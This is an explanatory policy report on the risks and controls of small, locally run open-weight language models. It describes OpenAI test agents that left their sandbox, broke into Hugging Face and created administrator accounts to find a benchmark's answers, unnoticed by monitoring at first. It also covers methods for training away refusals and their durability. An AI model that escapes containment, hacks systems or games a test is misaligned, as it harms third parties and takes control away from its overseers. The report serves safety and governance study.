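Puri estimated the computing power needed for digital fraud, disinformation and sexual extortion using models below 30 billion parameters. He based each simulated campaign on a real case and broke it into the texts, images or speech that a model would have to produce. He measured the computation needed for each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, then varied the number and length of the pieces and the size of the model.

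He based the disinformation campaign on a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages over two weeks around the Brexit referendum. His simulation has 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each. He based the email fraud campaign on the case of Ubiquiti, a network equipment maker that lost more than $46 million in 2015 to people impersonating its employees. The other campaigns involve producing fake nude images and answering phone calls in a cloned voice.

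A single V100 or the chip in a high-end Mac could supply the compute in most of the estimates. US export controls covered neither chip. Puri had raised his upper estimates tenfold to allow for work he had left out, but ten V100s would still exceed the highest estimate for any of the campaigns. He says such a system would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

PrismML's speed measurements support his conclusion for text. The simulated disinformation campaign needs 2.5 to 10 million tokens. At 26 tokens per second, a MacBook Pro running a compressed 27-billion-parameter model could write them in one to five days.

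Puri then asked whether much lower compute limits would solve the problem. He estimated that five ordinary uses of AI all need more computation than any of the campaigns, so lower limits would hit businesses and researchers first. The table compares these estimates with figures for the two text campaigns, calculated by multiplying his ranges for model size and number of tokens by two operations per parameter.

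| Work | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to one company | 1,000–750,000 |
| Disinformation campaign | 10,000–600,000 |
| Transcribing a call centre's calls for eight hours | 10–100 |
| Screening a company's email for eight hours | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects from a car for four hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 1–10 million |

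By this calculation, the disinformation campaign needs more computation than the call centre or the email screening, which contradicts Puri's claim about all five uses. He also gets the email figure wrong, multiplying 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens to get 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. With the correct figure, the screening would need about 10 quadrillion operations, which is only the bottom of the disinformation range.

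His practical point still holds, because harmful and ordinary uses need similar amounts of computation. A limit low enough to prevent the disinformation campaign would also stop the protein research. But this is an argument against limiting the use of chips, and it has little bearing on training thresholds. Even the largest of the five ordinary uses takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU's lower threshold of 10²³. Lawmakers could apply stricter duties to models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP without affecting any of these uses. The burden would fall on developers of mid-sized models, and a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could still be below that threshold.

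The simulation also measures only computation. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully. He cites an experiment in which models with 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones, but writing a persuasive message is only one step in a campaign. His email scenario assumes that the attacker already controls company accounts, and the disinformation scenario leaves out the work of running thousands of accounts undetected. Criminals and propagandists carried out both original campaigns before capable language models existed. Small models may make such campaigns cheaper and more convincing, but the simulation doesn't measure by how much.

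### The case for watching the largest developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why overseeing the largest developers is still useful as training gets cheaper. Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). They also let developers train a better model on a given budget, which benefits the largest developers too (the performance effect). By the time a smaller company reaches a dangerous capability, the largest developers may already have reached a more dangerous one.

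The time in between gives governments a warning. If the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of e every year, a developer with a smaller budget reaches the leader's present level after

ln(leader's budget / smaller budget) / ln e

years. With budgets of $100 million and $1 million and a fourfold yearly fall in cost, this takes 3.3 years. With a tenfold fall, it takes two. During that time, the leader could test the capability, warn the government and help to build defences, for example by finding and repairing software flaws that a weaker model could later exploit. Pilz and colleagues caution that defence may be much harder in biotechnology, even with a better model.

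The basic model in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* assumes that all developers benefit equally from new methods and that their budgets stay the same. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the warning time. Heim and Pilz acknowledge that publishing a model's parameters shortens it drastically, because other people no longer have to train anything. For someone with a gaming graphics card, the warning time is therefore the lag of about a year between the frontier and small open models, not the several years that the budget formula suggests.

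A year is still useful if governments know what is coming, because patching software or training bank staff to recognise cloned voices takes months. A compute threshold helps by requiring the developers likely to see a new capability first to test for it and report incidents. Heim and Pilz also point to an exception in some specialised models, such as ones that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host, which could help develop biological weapons without ever needing much training compute.

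Heim and Koessler call the compute threshold an "initial filter", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it the same way. The threshold identifies models that need a closer look, and more precise tests then determine which safety measures they need. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), objects that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Using the threshold as a filter partly answers her objection, because a filter can be useful without measuring risk exactly.

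A compute threshold still has to let through only models that don't need a closer look, which is hard when small models are capable. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually. Even if algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, it grows 27-fold between 2023 and 2026. By that estimate, the 27-billion-parameter example has the same effective compute as a 2023 model trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. A limit on effective compute would catch it, but regulators would first have to agree on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates differ enormously.

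### What other rules would catch

A capability test could identify a capable small model regardless of how its developer trained it. A regulator might require extra safety measures for any model that can break into a simulated company network. European law already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria for systemic risk. But according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 and gave those criteria a lower priority.

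Capability tests are expensive and need experts, and developers release far too many small models to test them all thoroughly. Puri adds that benchmarks go out of date and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the regulator's test. Test scores also depend on the number of attempts and the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A regulator would have to test small models with good tools and plenty of inference compute, and repeat the tests when better harnesses appear.

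Another option is to regulate developers above a revenue or spending threshold, whatever the size of their models. Alibaba and Google, which make two of the main families of small open models, would exceed any plausible revenue threshold. California applies its revenue test only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover small models. Without that condition, the law would cover every model from a large developer, including many harmless ones. It would still miss a new company that compresses or retrains someone else's model, and a foreign developer might ignore it.

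Rules on use apply to what people do with a model. Fraud is illegal whether the criminal uses a frontier model, a small local one or none at all. Such rules also cover tools, harnesses and later modifications, which pre-release tests miss.

| Rule | New frontier model | Large company's small open model | Small company's modified copy | Fraud from a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | No |
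| Capability test | Yes | If it reaches the set level | If someone tests it | No |
| Duties above a revenue level | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules on uses | Only harmful uses | Only harmful uses | Only harmful uses | Yes, if police find the person |

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests or with the number of users. Counting users would catch a small model that millions of people use through one company's app, since the company has the figures. It works less well for local models, because download counts don't show how many people use a model, how many copies they have passed on or what they do with it. Rules on how models are used have a similar weakness, because they are normally enforced after the harm is done, and a person who runs a model at home leaves no provider records that could help the police.

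## What control remains once a model runs on its user's own device

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check and record every request, and it can shut the model down. Nobody can do these things for a model that people run on their own devices. Developers can train some caution into the model before release, but users can weaken that caution. Other controls apply to things a person needs besides a model, such as an email account, an unpatched computer to attack or an order of DNA.

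### What a provider can do with a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model and every answer from it goes through the provider's computers. The provider can run a classifier, usually a smaller model, on both to estimate whether the text belongs to a harmful task, and block text that probably does. The provider can also check who its customers are and look for patterns across many requests. The table compares these controls with what remains after a user downloads the model.

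| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking harmful requests and answers | The provider can check all of them | The user can switch the checks off |
| Logs and customer records | The provider can keep them | The user decides what to keep |
| Closing an account | The person loses access | There is no account |
| Correcting a fault | Every user gets the correction | Users get it only if they install a new version |
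| Withdrawing or pausing the model | All use stops | Existing copies keep working |
| Terms of use | The provider can cut off anyone who breaks them | The developer has to find the person and take legal action |
| Refusals trained into the model | The provider controls any change to the parameters | The user can train them away |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show the difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

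A licence still formally applies after a model is downloaded, but it is hard to enforce. For example, Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

Controls on hosted models sometimes fail too, when users trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. The provider can then study its logs, fix the weakness for everyone and close the user's account.

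### OpenAI's response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the test without the classifiers and instructions that protect its public products. The agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. No person had told them to do this. The table is based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

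| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI took a compromised software service offline, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
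| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and connected their activity to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family and locked the parameters |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |

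The steps from 19 July on depended on OpenAI's control of its machines. It had records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, so it could trace the attack and let outsiders study it. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, which covers only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI could also stop every copy of the main model, an internal research prototype, because it had never released the parameters. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, but it found one more version running on 29 July.

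OpenAI had these powers but did not use them in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the company has changed. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The monitoring estimate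 is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors with this incident in mind and the next incident may look different.

Part of the protection comes from the harness. When OpenAI repeated the test with the harness and instructions from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. People who run a local model choose their own harness and instructions, so they can keep or omit this kind of protection.

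### The same agents on private hardware

If the agents had run on a private computer, a careful owner could have kept similar logs and stopped the agents by switching off the machine. An inattentive owner might never have noticed the attack, and an owner who wanted the attack would have had no reason to stop it. Deleting the owner's copy of an open-weight model would achieve much less than locking OpenAI's prototype did, because anyone could download the model again.

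Hugging Face's own defences would have worked just as well against a model running on its user's own device, because they didn't depend on help from the model's provider. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company contained the attack without knowing which model was behind it. It detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort its security alerts. It then closed the two flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

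An unknown attacker running the model at home would have been harder to trace. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the connection after finding that they held the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI could then check its own records. Without such records, Hugging Face would have had to rely on the police and the other online services that the agents had used. Meanwhile, the attacker could have moved on to another target.

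Private hardware limits the scale of an attack. A MacBook Pro that writes 26 tokens per second produces about 2.2 million tokens a day. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning, so a similar attack would probably need many data-centre chips. A company renting out those chips could cut off the attacker if it knew how they were being used. Writing a fraudulent email or a set of harmful instructions takes far less computation, so limited hardware does not prevent it.

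The main model in the attack was probably also much better at hacking than the models that fit on a gaming graphics card today. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, but gives no date.

### Refusals that users can train away

After pretraining, most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, using examples of such requests with suitable refusals or reinforcement learning that rewards refusing. This changes what the model tends to write but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can make the model use that knowledge again.

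Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by the number of training steps it withstands, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once. According to Casper's 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the best safeguards added after pretraining usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile training, or a couple of hundred at most. He found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, so people can get such a model without knowing how to make one.

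Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which this happened when users adapted a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. A company that retrains a local model on its own documents should therefore check afterwards that the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model can't provide information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing certain biology texts from the training data. They tested the models on a public set of questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

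The filter first flags documents that contain enough words from a list. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few to be flagged. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selects which flagged documents to remove. The whole process takes less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, including many harmless ones.

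The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse on the chosen topics but matched the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the original training text, so someone with more text and computation might undo more of the filtering's effect.

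This result fits Li's argument that models have to store facts individually, since an attacker has to put back each missing fact. Filtering should work less well for skills, which a model can learn from many kinds of text. Casper and colleagues find that filtering is most durable when it removes a whole scientific field. Filtering does little to change general tendencies, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

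The evidence from larger models is mixed. One attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, perhaps because of how the developers carried it out. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also weak by current standards. Larger models may learn more from each text, and nobody yet knows whether they need stricter filters.

### How retrieval and tools restore what filtering removed

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the input, for example after a search. Retrieval can supply what filtering removed, just as it supplies obscure facts that small models lack. Filtering still offers some protection, because the user has to know what to search for and the model has to understand what it finds.

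Tools might also supply missing skills, as GPT-5's tools did to some extent for GPT-5-nano. A model that lacks a dangerous skill might run a program that a more capable model wrote, though these studies didn't test that.

Circuit breaking addresses part of this problem by training the model so that its internal calculations go wrong when a dangerous topic comes up, even if the relevant text is in the input. O'Brien and colleagues found that this worked well together with filtering, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with retrieved documents.

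### Training a model to resist changes

Some developers try to make the parameters themselves harder to modify. During training, they simulate attempts to remove a safeguard and adjust the model so that these attempts work less well. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method of this kind because it was expensive and unreliable. In earlier tests, it had not held up well against further training and had made the model's writing noticeably worse.

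It is hard to tell which methods are best because studies have used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running a common set of tests on 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of modification. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard. If so, the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards so slow and expensive that fewer people succeed.

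### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If users can remove a model's safeguards, testing only the published version will underestimate the risk. OpenAI took this into account in 2025 when it prepared gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, describes how in July the company delayed the release to run more safety tests. OpenAI trained a version to carry out malicious tasks and measured how capable it became. It concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and released it.

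OpenAI had assumed that people would make versions of the model without safeguards, so the hundreds that followed don't show that its test failed. The comparison with existing models is a bigger weakness. Each new release raises the level of risk that the next developer can call normal, so small increases could add up to a large one. The comparison with closed models is also questionable, because their providers can still block requests and withdraw the models.

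A worst-case test also covers only the methods known at the time. In early 2025, for example, researchers turned an existing open-weight model into a reasoning model with only 1,000 worked examples. Harnesses have also improved since then. A model that passes such a test today may become more dangerous in two years, and its developer won't be able to take it back by then.

Other developers have not adopted OpenAI's approach consistently. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. There was still no common standard in 2026. Casper and his colleagues looked at popular open-weight models and found little consistent reporting on how developers had made them safe. Some of the most useful evidence came from outsiders after release, such as AISI's tests of how well GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could attack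 computer networks. Such tests can warn defenders, but they come too late to influence the decision to release a model.

### Tiered and delayed release

Developers can share a model without making its parameters public. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system, in which developers share a model more widely when they have stronger evidence that it is safe. For a risky model with scientific value, they suggest letting only researchers with verified credentials download it, as some medical databases do. A developer could also let researchers experiment with the model on a controlled server without handing over the parameters.

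Restricting who can download a model protects against casual misuse, but the model can still leak. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted the parameters online within about a week. Keeping the model on a controlled server avoids this risk, but users then can't work offline and depend on whoever runs the server.

Another option is for the developer to publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. Each request then needs both the user's computer and the server, so the developer can still refuse it. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open problem because developers have yet to show that it is secure and fast enough. Splitting the model this way also removes much of the reason for running it locally.

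A developer can also delay publishing the parameters. In the meantime, it could offer the model through its own service, see how people misuse it and improve the safeguards. Software companies and banks would have time to prepare too.

Delay helps only if no other developer publishes something similar first. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks at about that time. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous. Still, the example shows that one company's caution can achieve little when others follow different rules.

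### Controls outside the model

Many harmful plans need something a language model can't supply. For instance, a person who wants to make a dangerous virus may have to order DNA, and the company that makes the DNA can check the order against known dangerous sequences. Petropoulos and colleagues call for stricter screening of such orders. This screening doesn't depend on which model the customer used, if any.

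| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Orders for known dangerous sequences | Suppliers that don't screen, and harms that don't involve DNA |
| Rules on email, payment and social media services | Fraud and mass posting through accounts on those services | Material that stays on a private device |
| Rules on model-hosting sites | Easy access to models with their safeguards removed | Existing copies and sites with looser rules |
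| Faster software patching | Attacks on flaws that someone has already found | Unknown flaws, stolen passwords and deceived employees |
| Preparing during the lag | Misuse that frontier models make visible first | Harms that have no good defence |

These controls are weakest when the harmful act takes place entirely on the device. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove images of child sexual abuse from the internet, has found that offenders prefer open models for making such images. The models run offline, where no company can detect or block the material. A hosting site can remove models made for this purpose, but it can't delete copies that people already have.

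Faster patching would help most against ordinary cyber attacks. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program for managing software packages. OpenAI reported the flaws to Artifactory's maker and helped check the patches. Many companies could install such patches within the lag of about a year, though some old equipment never gets one.

People who use downloaded models need protection as well. Open-weight models often pass through several hands, and anyone who modified one could have added a hidden harmful behaviour. Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI, whose software has found vulnerabilities in thousands of published models. The software can't guarantee that a model is safe, so downloading models directly from their original developers is still sensible.

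### What people gain from running their own model

The attack on Hugging Face also shows why people want models that no provider controls. The company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and it first tried hosted frontier models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's. Safety systems blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the systems could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

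Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and a provider can partly solve the problem by giving verified defenders wider access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, so Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model of their own ready. GLM-5.2 needs far more memory than a gaming card has, and Hugging Face doesn't report whether a smaller model would have been good enough.

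The second benefit in this case was privacy. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems. A doctor with patient records, a lawyer or a journalist protecting a source may have similar reasons to use a local model. With a hosted model, they have to trust any promise the provider makes not to keep their data. A local model keeps data private only if its tools do too, since a web search or a "hybrid" feature can send parts of a document elsewhere.

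Local models also work without an internet connection, which matters on a ship, in a remote clinic or during a network failure. They keep working if a provider goes bankrupt, raises its prices or closes a customer's account. A provider that can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw one that people rely on, and a government could pressure it to do so. A downloaded copy protects users against this, although they still depend on a few large companies to publish better models.

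Independent safety research needs open parameters too. Researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model, modify it and publish experiments that others can repeat exactly. Research on closed models depends much more on what their developers allow. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study the effects of filtering, and *TamperBench* would be impossible without access to parameters. DeepSeek's R1 gave outside researchers a model close to the frontier to study.

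The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. They acknowledge that there are few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models themselves. The case for privacy and independence is stronger because both follow directly from running the model on the user's own device.

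### Whether there is a plan for loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't readily stop it. Some writers on AI safety argue that nobody has a plan for this with open models. Most research on controlling AI assumes that the developer takes basic precautions, such as monitoring the system. Once capable agents can run on private hardware, someone will eventually run one without any precautions. In 2023, an anonymous developer even told an early agent to "destroy humanity", though it did no serious damage.

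Banning such models would be very difficult. The ban would have to cover nearly every country, because a copy published in one is available in all of them. Governments would have less than a year to agree on it if they waited until a frontier model showed the danger. Strict laws have failed to eliminate pirated films or illegal images, and enforcing this ban might require governments to search private computers. Even many people who worry about open models consider that degree of surveillance unacceptable.

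One reply is that the largest developers will encounter the problem first, which will give the world time to respond. The July incident supports this only in part. OpenAI published a detailed account, but only after the victim had announced the attack, and it had overlooked signs of the problem since May. An early warning helps only if the company recognises it and tells others. Laws that require incident reports make this more likely.

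Another reply is that well-controlled models can protect people against uncontrolled ones, especially if the controlled models are more capable and have more chips to run on. Hugging Face's experience is encouraging, because it used AI to detect the attack and work out what had happened, but only after the agents had entered its systems. In biology, attack may be much easier than defence, and a small amount of computation could be enough to give an attacker useful advice.

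Nobody can recall an open model or reliably stop every copy, as sceptics say, but developers and governments can still reduce the risk. Filtering, worst-case tests, DNA screening and faster patching each make some kinds of harm less likely, and governments can adopt them without a worldwide ban. They all work better if they are in place before a dangerous model is available for download.
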